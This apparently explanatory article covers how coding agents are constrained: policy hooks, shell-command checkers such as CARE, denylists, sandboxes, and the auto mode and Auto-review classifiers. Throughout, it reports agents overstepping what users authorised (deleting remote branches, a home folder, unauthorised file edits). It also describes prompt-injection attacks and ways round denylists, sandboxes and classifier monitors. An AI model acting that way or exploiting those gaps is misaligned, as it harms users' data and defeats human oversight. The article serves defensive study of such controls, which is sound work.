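These guarantees cover only traffic that passes through the gateway. That may be nearly everything a customer-service agent does, but a coding agent edits files, runs tests and uses Git locally. If it has a shell with network access and finds a deployment credential in a configuration file, it could contact the deployment service directly. The company therefore has to keep the credential only on the gateway, or have the deployment service refuse requests from anywhere else.

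### The Agent Control Standard

Every harness has its own hooks, so a company that wants one decision point for several agents has to write a connection for each. The Agent Control Standard, launched in May 2026, is an attempt to define common hooks. A hook fires when, for example, an agent receives input, calls a tool, stores a memory or starts another agent. A separate component then returns a decision to allow, deny or modify the action before it takes effect. Staff at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, coordinated the project at its launch. In September, OWASP (2026) announced that the standard had become part of its work on AI security.

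The Agent Control Standard project describes version 0.1 as a public preview and leaves a working implementation to version 1. Proposed text for version 0.1.0 defines 16 hooks and adds two outcomes, "ask" and "defer". It also requires a session history that links each entry to the previous ones with a cryptographic hash, so that later tampering can be detected. An optional part records where data came from, information that designs such as CaMeL and FIDES need. At the launch, a group was still working on the extension for coding agents, which covers file edits and command execution.

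A common interface makes rules easier to move from one agent to another, but how well they are enforced depends on the harness. If the harness performs some actions without firing a hook, the decision point never receives those actions.

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* is a separate project with the same initials. One file lists which rules run at which of eight points in an agent's work, and the rules can be written in Cedar or another policy language. According to *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the host program collects the relevant facts at each point and carries out the verdict. If those facts are wrong or incomplete, the verdict may be wrong too.

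### When every step is permitted

Suppose the invoice agent is allowed to read any file in the project, edit test files, push to feature branches and publish a preview of a branch for colleagues. It reads a file of real customer invoices, copies some into a test page, pushes the branch and publishes the preview. The policy allows each call, but if the preview is public, together they expose customers' data. An attacker might have arranged this, or the agent might have copied the invoices to make the test page realistic.

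A decision point that judges each call in isolation can prevent this only by forbidding one of the steps altogether, and all four are useful. To judge the combination, it needs a record of what has already happened:

```text
decide(principal, action, resource, context, state) → permit | deny | ask
update(state, action, result) → new state
```

The simplest state to keep is a count of calls. Strands Agents counts the successful calls to each tool, and a rule can refuse further calls above a limit. Sigdel and Baral also use budgets for cost and retries. Without enforcement, their simulated workflows made 3.8 times as many calls as the tasks required. Under the strictest policy, they made 1.4 times as many, partly because some tasks ended early. A limit is a good defence against an agent that deletes hundreds of branches one at a time, but it would not stop an agent from publishing the customer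 invoices, which takes a single call.

Limits also have to cover the right period. A limit that resets with each run would not stop a slow leak through issue labels, but a daily limit across all runs might. Agents working in parallel need a shared count for the same reason.

A history of what the agent has read can prevent the invoice leak. The harness could set a flag when the agent opens a file of customer data, and a Cedar rule could then forbid publication:

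```cedar
forbid (
  principal is Agent,
  action == Action::"publish_preview",
  resource
)
when { context.has_read_customer_data };
```

A similar rule would have stopped the leak through a public comment that Noma demonstrated. The harness has to set the flag itself and keep it for the rest of the session, even when the agent starts a second agent or the harness compresses the history. It also has to track every way the agent can read the data. A gateway can record that the agent fetched an invoice from a billing service, but not that it opened a local copy.

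A single flag is crude because once the agent has opened one customer file, it can't publish any preview in that session, even of a page with no customer data. More precise tracking would follow the data from file to file, as Flowsh does, but this makes enforcement more complicated. A simpler solution is to start a new session with a fresh copy of the project for the preview, or to return "ask" and let the developer check the page.

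Someone also has to anticipate the dangerous combination. Microsoft is trying to reduce that dependence on foresight with what it calls guardian agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray*, reports that they monitor other agents and restrict their access when they detect risky behaviour. They could catch a sequence that no rule covers. But the monitor has to recognise the danger before the last step, and publishing a preview after an afternoon of ordinary work on invoices may not look risky.

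## Can a shell command be judged before it runs?

A rule about pushing code is easy to evaluate because the request names an action and a branch. A shell command is harder to evaluate because the decision point has to work out from a line of text what the command will do on the machine.

### What `npm test` runs

`npm test` is the usual way to run a JavaScript project's tests. The command contains no file names or options, so its text doesn't show what will run. npm opens the project's `package.json`, finds the entry called "test" and gives its text to a shell. That text normally starts a test program, which loads the test files, the code under test and any packages they depend on. Any of these could delete files or open a network connection.

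The agent working on the invoice bug runs `npm test` before its fix and again afterwards. The command is the same both times, but the second run includes code the agent has just written. If the agent had downloaded a stranger's pull request in between, the command would run the stranger's code. A rule that permits `npm test` therefore permits whatever test code is in the project's files when the command runs.

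The shell also changes a command before any program starts. It replaces variables with their values, expands wildcards into file names and runs commands nested inside other commands. If a checker interprets the text even slightly differently from the shell, it can approve a command that does something else when it runs. Claude Code had such a flaw in versions before 1.0.93, where its read-only check approved some commands that could do more than read. Anthropic also warns that setting a variable in front of a command can change which program runs, so Claude Code doesn't automatically approve `npm test` with a variable set before it.

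Some questions about a command have exact answers. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) uses the shell's own parser to check the syntax and looks up whether the named program exists. On a set of 9,930 commands, these two checks never rejected a valid command. They caught half of the invalid ones and missed the other half, which had options the program doesn't accept. The checks can save an agent a wasted step, but they test only whether a command can run, and a command that deletes a database can pass both.

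### Denylist, allowlist and ask-list

*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes three lists that most coding agents with shell access use to sort commands. The harness first checks the command against a denylist and refuses it if any rule matches. If the command is on the allowlist, the harness runs it without asking. Everything else falls on the ask-list, which is usually implicit, and goes to the user or to a model acting as judge. A developer might forbid commands that delete folders, allow searches and `npm test`, and leave the rest to be decided case by case.

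A denylist rule matches the text of a command, but the developer who wrote the rule wanted to prevent an effect, which can usually be produced in many ways. Chen and Lin tested 1,709 real denylists and found that, depending on the kind of file operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists meant to block it did not fully do so.

A denylist of command forms therefore doesn't bound what an agent can do. Each new entry closes one gap without showing how many remain. Many projects also keep the list in their public repository, where an attacker can read it. Even without an attacker, an overeager agent that is refused may look for another way to finish the job. A denylist is still useful against honest mistakes, since a careless agent will probably use the most common form of a command, but it shouldn't be the only protection for a production database.

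An allowlist is safer for the same reason default deny is, but it still matches the text of a command. Once `npm test` is on the list, the harness approves it even though what the command does can change.

### How CARE scores a command

A checker can do better than compare text with a list. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built one for commands written for Linux shells. It receives a single command and some information about the file system, such as where the project folder is and where links lead. It does not receive the user's request or the earlier conversation. The command goes through seven stages:

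1. CARE normalises the command. It removes outer layers, such as one shell started inside another, and decodes simple disguises without running anything. It keeps the original text as well.
2. It parses the result into a tree that separates programs, arguments and redirections. If parsing fails and the text contains high-risk words, CARE refuses the command at once.
3. It assesses the meaning by assigning the main program to a risk class, from harmless reading to destruction. Certain options and combinations raise the score.
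4. It checks every path in the command. Reading a system file scores low and writing to one scores high, while files that hold secrets score high either way.
5. It compares the command with 139 patterns of known dangerous behaviour. Most come from two public catalogues of attack techniques, and each rule records its origin.
6. It applies a policy, which combines the results into one score and sorts the command into allow, deny or doubtful.
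7. It consults a language model about doubtful commands.

All the partial scores lie between 0 and 1, and the default policy weighs them like this:

score = 0.3 · meaning + 0.3 · path + 0.3 · pattern + 0.1 · structure

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and denies one that scores 0.35 or more. In one worked example, a command sets a program to run when the shell closes. Only the meaning stage flags it, with a score of 0.60, so the total is 0.18, which falls in the doubtful range between the two thresholds. The model classifies the command as an attempt to leave something behind on the machine and denies it.

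This sum has the same weakness as Sigdel and Baral's risk score, because even the highest possible path score adds only 0.3, which is not enough for a denial. CARE therefore denies some doubtful commands without sending them to the model, including any that write to a protected path or touch a file of secrets. When the researchers switched off the path rule, CARE sent 88 cases to the model instead of 23, and detection fell from 75.9% to 70.0%.

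### What CARE caught and missed

The main test set has 549 commands, 220 dangerous and 329 safe. Most of the dangerous commands come from a public library of security tests and a benchmark of risky code, and most of the safe ones come from a collection of everyday shell commands. Liu and colleagues tuned CARE on other commands and kept close variants of the same command out of the test.

| Check | Dangerous commands detected | False alarms | Mean delay |
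|---|---|---|---|
| 22 text patterns | 17.3% | 0% | 0.01 ms |
| Language model judging every command | 67.3% | 11.2% | 45.9 ms |
| Granite Guardian, a safety classifier from IBM | 82.3% | 45.9% | 17.2 ms |
| CARE without its model | 75.9% | 1.8% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE | 75.9% | 0.9% | 2.3 ms |

CARE detected 167 of the 220 dangerous commands and wrongly blocked 3 of the 329 safe ones, so its false-negative rate, the share of dangerous commands it let through, was about 24%. The model's only effect was to allow three harmless commands that copied files between computers and would otherwise have been blocked, too few to be statistically significant. It was a fairly small open model, and a leading one might judge better, though more slowly.

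Detection fell the most, to 42.3%, without the stage that assesses meaning. It fell to 52.7% without the path check and to 60.9% without the catalogue of attack patterns. So working out what a program does and where it does it helps more than recognising known attacks, which is consistent with the problems with denylists.

CARE can also catch far more, but with more interruptions for users. Lowering the threshold for doubtful commands from 0.15 to 0.10, without the model, raised detection to 96.8% and false alarms to 23.1%. The check would then stop nearly one in four safe commands, and I doubt many developers would leave it on.

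The results were weaker on other material. On three other test sets, CARE wrongly blocked between 8.1% and 13.0% of the safe commands, some of which were written to look dangerous. Liu and colleagues also had a coding model write 600 commands for harmful tasks and ran them in a container. With no check, 74.8% succeeded. CARE reduced this to 52.5%. CARE without its model reduced it further, to 37.3%, because the model approved commands that the earlier stages had flagged. The same model had written the attacks, which may be why it approved them.

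The paper illustrates its main results by assuming that 1% of an agent's commands are dangerous. Out of 10,000 commands, CARE would stop 76 dangerous ones, miss 24 and block 90 harmless ones. Blocking 90 harmless commands is a modest interruption, but the 24 misses are harder to accept, especially since a hijacked agent can try again. If each attempt had an independent 24% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed more than half the time.

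CARE also checks each command separately, so it can miss harm that builds up over several commands. It doesn't solve the `npm test` problem either. It looks up where a path leads but doesn't read the project's test files, so it would presumably approve the command whatever those files contain. The test set can't expose this weakness because its labels are based on the command alone, and ordinary uses of npm, pip and make are labeled safe.

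### Narrow tools instead of a shell

A team can avoid much of this guesswork by taking the shell away. The agent then gets a set of narrow tools, each of which does one thing and takes typed arguments:

```text
run_tests(suite: "unit" | "database")
search_code(text: string, folder: ProjectPath)
push(branch: FeatureBranch)
```

The harness contains the actual commands. When the agent calls `search_code`, the harness starts the search program directly and passes the text as a single argument. No shell interprets the text, much as a database doesn't interpret a value passed to a prepared statement as SQL. The harness must still prevent the search program from treating the text as an option. The `ProjectPath` type accepts only paths that are inside the project after the harness has followed any links. A policy decision point can evaluate these calls directly because each one names an action and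 its target.

Tools can also have labels that describe their effects. OpenAI says that Codex can ask for approval when a tool from a connected app is labeled as having side effects. Codex always asks if the tool is labeled destructive, even if it is also labeled read-only. A general shell can't have a useful label because the same tool lists files and deletes them. The labels also depend on whoever wrote the tool, so they are a poor safeguard if that person is dishonest or careless.

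Narrow tools suit narrow jobs, such as sorting bug reports. They suit general programming less well, because somebody has to build a tool for every step the agent might need. According to Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, the agent may run shells, Git, Python, package managers, build tools and whatever other programs it chooses. OpenAI rejected one of Windows' own isolation features because it suits applications whose needs are known in advance.

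`run_tests` still runs the project's code. Its argument limits which test suite runs, but not what the tests do. A sensible compromise is to give the agent narrow tools for pushing, publishing and deploying, where the harness can hold the credentials, and a restricted shell for everything else.

### How a sandbox limits a running command

A sandbox restricts the shell without interpreting the command. The operating system starts the command with reduced permissions, and every program the command starts inherits them. These programs include Git, package managers and test runners, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. Anthropic points out that the boundary holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests", as `npm test` can.

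Wiesen's account of building the Windows version shows why the operating system has to enforce the restrictions. The first prototype tried to block network access with environment variables, which are settings that programs can read when they start. These settings directed web traffic to an address where nothing answered. Many ordinary tools followed them, but a program could ignore them and open its own connection. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" and notes that plenty of well-meaning software would have bypassed it too.

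The team then wanted to use the Windows firewall, but its rules couldn't single out commands that Codex ran under the developer's own account. So the current version creates separate user accounts for the sandbox, and firewall rules block all outgoing traffic from one of them. Setup requires administrator rights, which the team had hoped to avoid.

Claude Code and Codex have similar limits but different defaults:

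| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes |
| Where commands can write | Working folder, a temporary folder and folders the user adds | Workspace, including temporary folders |
| What commands can read | Almost the whole computer | Almost the whole computer |
| Network access | Only to approved domains, and none are approved at first | Off |
| Runs directly on Windows | No | Yes |

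Both products use Seatbelt, a feature of macOS, and a tool called bubblewrap on Linux. Both also protect some files inside the writable folders, so that a command can't rewrite the agent's own settings. Codex makes the `.git` folder read-only as well, which protects the project's saved history. An ordinary commit writes to that folder, so it has to run outside the sandbox.

By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if the computer doesn't support one or a required program is missing. An administrator can make it refuse to start instead, which seems the better choice for unattended work. Codex, by contrast, refuses to run a command if it can't enforce the selected limits, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. That document describes a newer way of setting the limits, which was still in beta in mid-2026.

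The broad reading access is a weakness in both. A test doesn't need the developer's login keys, but by default it can read them. The newer Codex settings let a developer close such gaps. For the invoice project, she could start from the standard workspace rules and make one file of passwords unreadable:

```toml
default_permissions = "invoice-fix"

[permissions.invoice-fix]
extends = ":workspace"

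[permissions.invoice-fix.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
".env" = "deny"

[permissions.invoice-fix.network]
enabled = false
```

More specific entries override broader ones, so the project stays writable while sandboxed commands cannot access `.env`. A test that needs a password from that file will fail. Claude Code can instead give the command a placeholder, which a proxy outside the sandbox replaces with the real password in requests to approved addresses. The proxy must decrypt the traffic to do this, and that setting is still experimental.

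File and network limits also depend on each other. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out any secret it can read. Without file limits, it could change a program that later runs outside the sandbox and has network access.

### Fewer prompts

A sandbox lets an agent run many commands without asking for permission, because the harness no longer has to predict exactly what they will do. Anthropic's internal testing found 84% fewer permission prompts with sandboxing, a figure that TrueFoundry, a vendor, repeats in its sandboxing guide. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that most of the remaining requests are for internet access.

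The two figures come from different products and measure different things, so they don't show that one sandbox is better than the other. They also count interruptions, not prevented harm. Still, sandboxes probably do reduce interruptions, which explains why companies have moved toward them. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* says that the company built a sandbox rather than an extremely detailed allowlist. With a sandbox, the developer has to judge only requests to go beyond its boundary.

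### When the tests need a database

In the invoice example, the wrong date may come from the database, so a useful test has to connect to it. On Linux, a command in Claude Code's sandbox can't directly reach a database running outside the sandbox on the same computer. Most database software also ignores the sandbox's proxy, so it can't connect to an approved remote server either. The test therefore fails even though the code may be fine.

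Claude Code may then ask to run the failed command again outside the sandbox. In manual mode, the developer sees a prompt marked "unsandboxed". But if she has already added a rule allowing `npm test` to avoid routine prompts, that rule also approves the second attempt, and the tests run outside the sandbox with her full permissions and no prompt.

She could also exempt the test command permanently, but Anthropic warns that the agent can edit an exempted script in the working folder and then run it outside the sandbox. A test suite carries this risk. She would be safer turning off unsandboxed retries and having the test command start its own temporary database, since a sandboxed command can reach servers it started itself. Alternatively, she could run Claude Code and a test database together in a container.

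### Misuse of permitted access

A sandbox enforces the limits it has, even bad ones. Zed, another code editor with a sandbox for agents, warns that if a user grants write access to her whole home folder, the sandbox won't stop the agent from adding a key that lets somebody else log in. Zed also warns that operating systems and its own software may contain bugs that let an agent exceed its limits.

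An agent can do damage even with sensible permissions. If it may edit the project, it can also delete a day's unsaved changes, because the sandbox has no rule that distinguishes the two. It may also write a file that does harm when someone later runs it outside the sandbox. Frequent commits and a backup protect against lost changes better than any check on the wording of a command.

Network permissions are just as imprecise. OpenAI notes that its domain rules don't determine whether an allowed destination is trustworthy. Many projects need GitHub, for example, but an attacker can have a GitHub account too, so a command could send private code to the attacker's account on an approved domain. By default, Claude Code's proxy checks only the hostname a command requests and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic.

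Claude Code's sandbox, like Codex's, doesn't cover tools from outside servers. It also doesn't cover Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages, so a secret that a sandboxed command prints could still leave in a web request. To prevent this, the developer has to restrict the web tool too, or run the whole agent in a container with its own network limits.

A sandbox, like a read-only file system, can't stop a test from deleting customer records in a production database if the test has permission and a password to use that database. Giving the agent a password for a test database and keeping the production password off the machine prevents this, whatever `npm test` runs.

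## Should a person or a model decide the unclear cases?

Suppose a developer asks her coding agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks the old ones by name and tries to delete them, although she may have meant only the copies on her laptop. Anthropic adapted this case from its incident log. A ban on deleting remote branches would also block developers who want them deleted, and a sandbox can't be configured to detect what she meant. Either a person or a model has to decide whether the request covers the command.

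### Approval fatigue

Coding agents used to leave such decisions to the user by asking before most commands. This causes approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve one request after another stop paying attention. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. An experiment that a research vendor ran for Anthropic provides better evidence that people stop paying attention.

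The vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode, the automated check that now replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

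Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Both missed another 110. If the testers had reviewed every command auto mode allowed, they would have caught about one in twenty of its misses.

The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

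The testers were not working on their own code, so a wrong answer had no consequences for them, and a developer with a production database to lose might read more closely. But they knew that someone was evaluating them (though not on what), which may have made them more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study measured attention more than judgement of unclear cases. Anthropic funded the study and sells the product that performed best. Boredom doesn't depend much on whose code it is, so the decline within a session seems the result most likely to hold elsewhere.

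Some users avoid the prompts by turning off all checks. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. It found that this happened most often in full access mode, with no sandbox or automatic reviewer (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model tried to set up a temporary folder by changing the setting that stores the location of the user's home folder, then deleted the home folder by mistake.

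### How auto mode reaches a decision

Auto mode is a policy decision point in which a second language model, the classifier, judges what the rules leave open. It became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's current documentation, interactive terminal sessions now start in it on every plan unless a setting says otherwise. Actions fall into three tiers:

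1. The harness applies the user's own rules and runs tools that can't change anything, such as file search, without further review. It sets aside any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
2. It also runs file edits inside the project without review, because version control can reverse them. Certain protected files are an exception.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

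The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter reads the transcript and outputs a single yes-or-no token, under an instruction to block when in doubt. Most actions pass the filter and run without further checks. For the rest, the classifier receives the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding.

The criteria are written in ordinary prose. Some prohibitions hold even if the user consents, such as the one on sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Others don't apply when there is a listed exception or the user explicitly requests the action. In its configuration guide, Anthropic explains that asking the agent to clean up a repository doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history, but asking it to force-push a particular branch does. By that standard, the developer with the old branches would have to say she wants the remote ones deleted.

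The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. Anthropic leaves out the explanations because an agent can generate persuasive reasons for a bad action, such as that the user implicitly agreed to it earlier. It leaves out the results because planted instructions arrive in them. If a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords somewhere for validation, the classifier receives the agent's attempt to send them but not the instruction, and the user's messages contain no such request.

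This makes some actions harder to judge. If the agent cancels job `abc123`, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. In Anthropic's tests, including the explanations and results made the classifier do worse on a set of overeager actions. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

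Later versions supply some of the missing context in other ways. Before running a command that could discard uncommitted work, the harness checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions. That file is often in the repository, so a team should review changes to it as carefully as changes to a build script.

Two further checks cover what the classifier might miss. A scanner examines tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they seem to contain planted instructions. The classifier also reviews any assignment the agent gives to a second agent before the second agent starts. After that, the assignment takes the place of the user's request, so everything in it would appear authorised.

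After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the ordinary prompts return. In March, unattended runs ended at that point. The current version refuses the action and lets the agent continue, which is more convenient but gives a persistent agent more attempts. Auto mode fails closed, meaning that the harness blocks the action if the classifier gives no usable answer.

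### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic published its first results in March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

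The slow check removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also lets through dangerous actions that the fast filter had stopped. A team that could tolerate one interruption in every twelve calls would be safer with the filter alone.

The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 overeager actions, about nine of which were missed, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards. It leaves out any that nobody noticed, and the tester study suggests that people fail to notice a lot.

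In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated weak evidence as consent. For example, one user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request but hadn't mentioned a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It considers auto mode a clear improvement for people who would otherwise skip every check, but arguably a step back for people who read each prompt carefully.

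Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% is for deliberate attacks, so it doesn't replace the 17% for overeager actions.

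Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting production data, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a model graded the sessions and users weren't assigned to a mode at random. Developers may well choose manual approval for their riskiest work.

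### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar check for Codex in April 2026, but placed it at the sandbox boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a second Codex agent that decides whether to allow requests to leave the sandbox. Anything the sandbox permits runs without review. OpenAI requires a sandbox for its own use of Codex and turns Auto-review on within it.

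In an illustrative snapshot of internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

The reviewer also gets more information than Claude Code's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up with read-only checks, though it rarely does. It can therefore find out whose job `abc123` is, but it also reads text that an attacker may have planted.

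A denial comes with a reason and an instruction not to seek the same outcome through a workaround. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. The user can approve one retry of a specific denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

On synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, extract secrets or upload data. The injection figure fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to block. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved, so it rarely blocks what users would allow. That approval rate is poor evidence of safety, however,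 because users approve almost everything.

Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system ever to offer firm guarantees. In their red-teaming, the reviewer wrongly approved some commands. They also warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check.

In the Trajectory Labs test, no prompt injection succeeded against Claude Code's auto mode. But even with Claude Code's permission checks bypassed, the success rate against Anthropic's newest models averaged only 0.09%. Nearly all the resistance came from the agent's own model, so the test shows very little about what auto mode adds. It shows more about Auto-review in Codex. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so Auto-review apparently prevented about 70% of the injections that would otherwise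 have succeeded.

The comparison between the companies is less reliable because Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection instead of either company's, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Auto mode had a perfect score, but Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an outside researcher, Rehberger, got past it in 60% to 80% of runs later in August, though with only five runs per configuration.

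### Why an independent test found 81% missed

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode in April 2026 and found that it missed 81.0% of unauthorised actions. They wrote 128 ordinary, non-adversarial requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The requests ranged from naming one exact target to remarking that some stale items "could use attention". Each request had a fixed list of permitted targets, and the simulated system also contained similar targets that were off limits, such as a colleague's job with nearly the same name.

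Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests in isolated containers. Another model then checked each of the 253 actions that changed something against the list of permitted targets. A person who reviewed 50 of these judgements agreed with 44. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions and blocked 22 of the 111 authorised ones.

The 81% miss rate is higher than Anthropic's 17% partly because Ji and colleagues counted every change the agent made, including 51 unauthorised edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't review. Of the 91 actions it did review, the classifier missed 64, or 70.3%.

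Those edits happened partly because the simulation kept its jobs and stored files as entries in project files. When the agent couldn't find the expected command, it edited the entries directly. A real computing cluster doesn't keep its job list in a developer's project folder, but many companies keep their server settings in project files, where an unreviewed edit can do real damage once another program applies it.

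The scenarios account for much of the remaining difference between the two rates. Anthropic's 52 actions came from real sessions in which somebody recognised that the agent had gone too far. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and they say the two rates aren't comparable. The 81% shows that the classifier is weak at working out exactly which of several similar things the user meant, but it isn't an estimate of how often auto mode fails in daily use.

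Some of the labels are also debatable. In one group of requests, the user asks for "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets, without saying "my", but the list of permitted targets includes only her own jobs. A careful colleague might have guessed that she meant only those.

### Stating what the request covers

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated how much such unstated rules matter. In November they gave the same 128 tasks to newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and to Qwen Code, a similar agent. The automatic checks missed 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. These figures don't rank the checks fairly, because each check judged only its own agent's actions. For Codex, the researchers also sent commands inside the sandbox to Auto-review, which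 normally handles only requests to leave the sandbox.

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, for example that the agent may delete only development files that belong to Alex and to the login component. They resubmitted the same actions to the same checks, without executing them:

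| Product | Out-of-scope actions missed, original request | Missed with scope stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Blocked with scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which is unusual because a stricter check normally blocks more harmless actions too. The agents also proposed no out-of-scope actions when they repeated all the tasks with the scope stated. The share of tasks that ended in exactly the right state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

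Using a stronger model as the checker did not make up for the missing sentence. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more actions with a stronger checker. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to perform the second check and the product treats a refusal as a block. With that checker, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions in another set of tasks, up from 23. The default checker was inconsistent too, missing 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three runs.

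Tool results made a difference only once the scope was clear. Yang and colleagues tested nine models with the same procedure. When a command cancelled a job by its number, the models missed 60% of the out-of-scope actions even with the scope stated, because the command didn't show who owned the job. They missed 4% when tool results were included. Withholding tool results, as Anthropic does, can therefore make checkers miss more out-of-scope actions. The tests don't measure how much withholding them protects against planted instructions, because the material the checkers read contained none.

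Codex made another kind of mistake by approving actions it had rated as poorly authorised. Its reviewer rates how well the request authorises an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the scope stated, it approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorised and of medium risk, usually on the grounds that they were small or reversible. A fixed rule to deny or ask whenever the authorisation rating is low would have prevented those approvals.

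The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, but a busy developer's instructions often won't be. Still, the experiment suggests that when a request is vague, the best decision is to ask the user rather than have the checker guess whether to permit or deny the action. If nobody has said whose jobs the agent may cancel, for example, the checker can't work out the answer, while the user can give it in a few seconds. Auto mode currently encourages the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions.

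### Judging what a command did

A model can also judge better if it has evidence of a command's effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system for cases like `npm test`, where the harm is in the code that the command starts. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command in that container without network access, and records which files it changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted. A model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper leaves the container as it is and gives the agent the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

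Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command started a tool that deleted or overwrote a protected file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions of these tasks, which used the same commands. One of the six systems was auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so its result doesn't measure Anthropic's product.

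Caper can reverse only what happens inside the container. It can't undo a production deployment or a sent email, so the decision whether to allow those actions still has to come before they happen.

### Which decisions suit a rule, a model or a person

A rule suits an action that should never happen and that somebody can describe exactly, such as an agent's push to `main`. It gives the same result every time. A user can also tell Claude Code in conversation not to push, and the classifier will treat that as a prohibition, but the instruction can disappear when the harness compresses the history. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee. The user's consent doesn't override the classifier's "hard deny" list, but the list is still prose that a model interprets, whereas a deny rule in the permission settings takes effect before the classifier runs.

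But a rule can give guarantees only about the cases it describes. For the many commands whose danger depends on the task, a model is the better judge. Installing a package or contacting an unfamiliar website may be exactly what the user asked for or a serious mistake, and there are too many such decisions for a person to make well. The model will get some of them wrong, so it should decide only when the sandbox limits the damage or someone can undo it.

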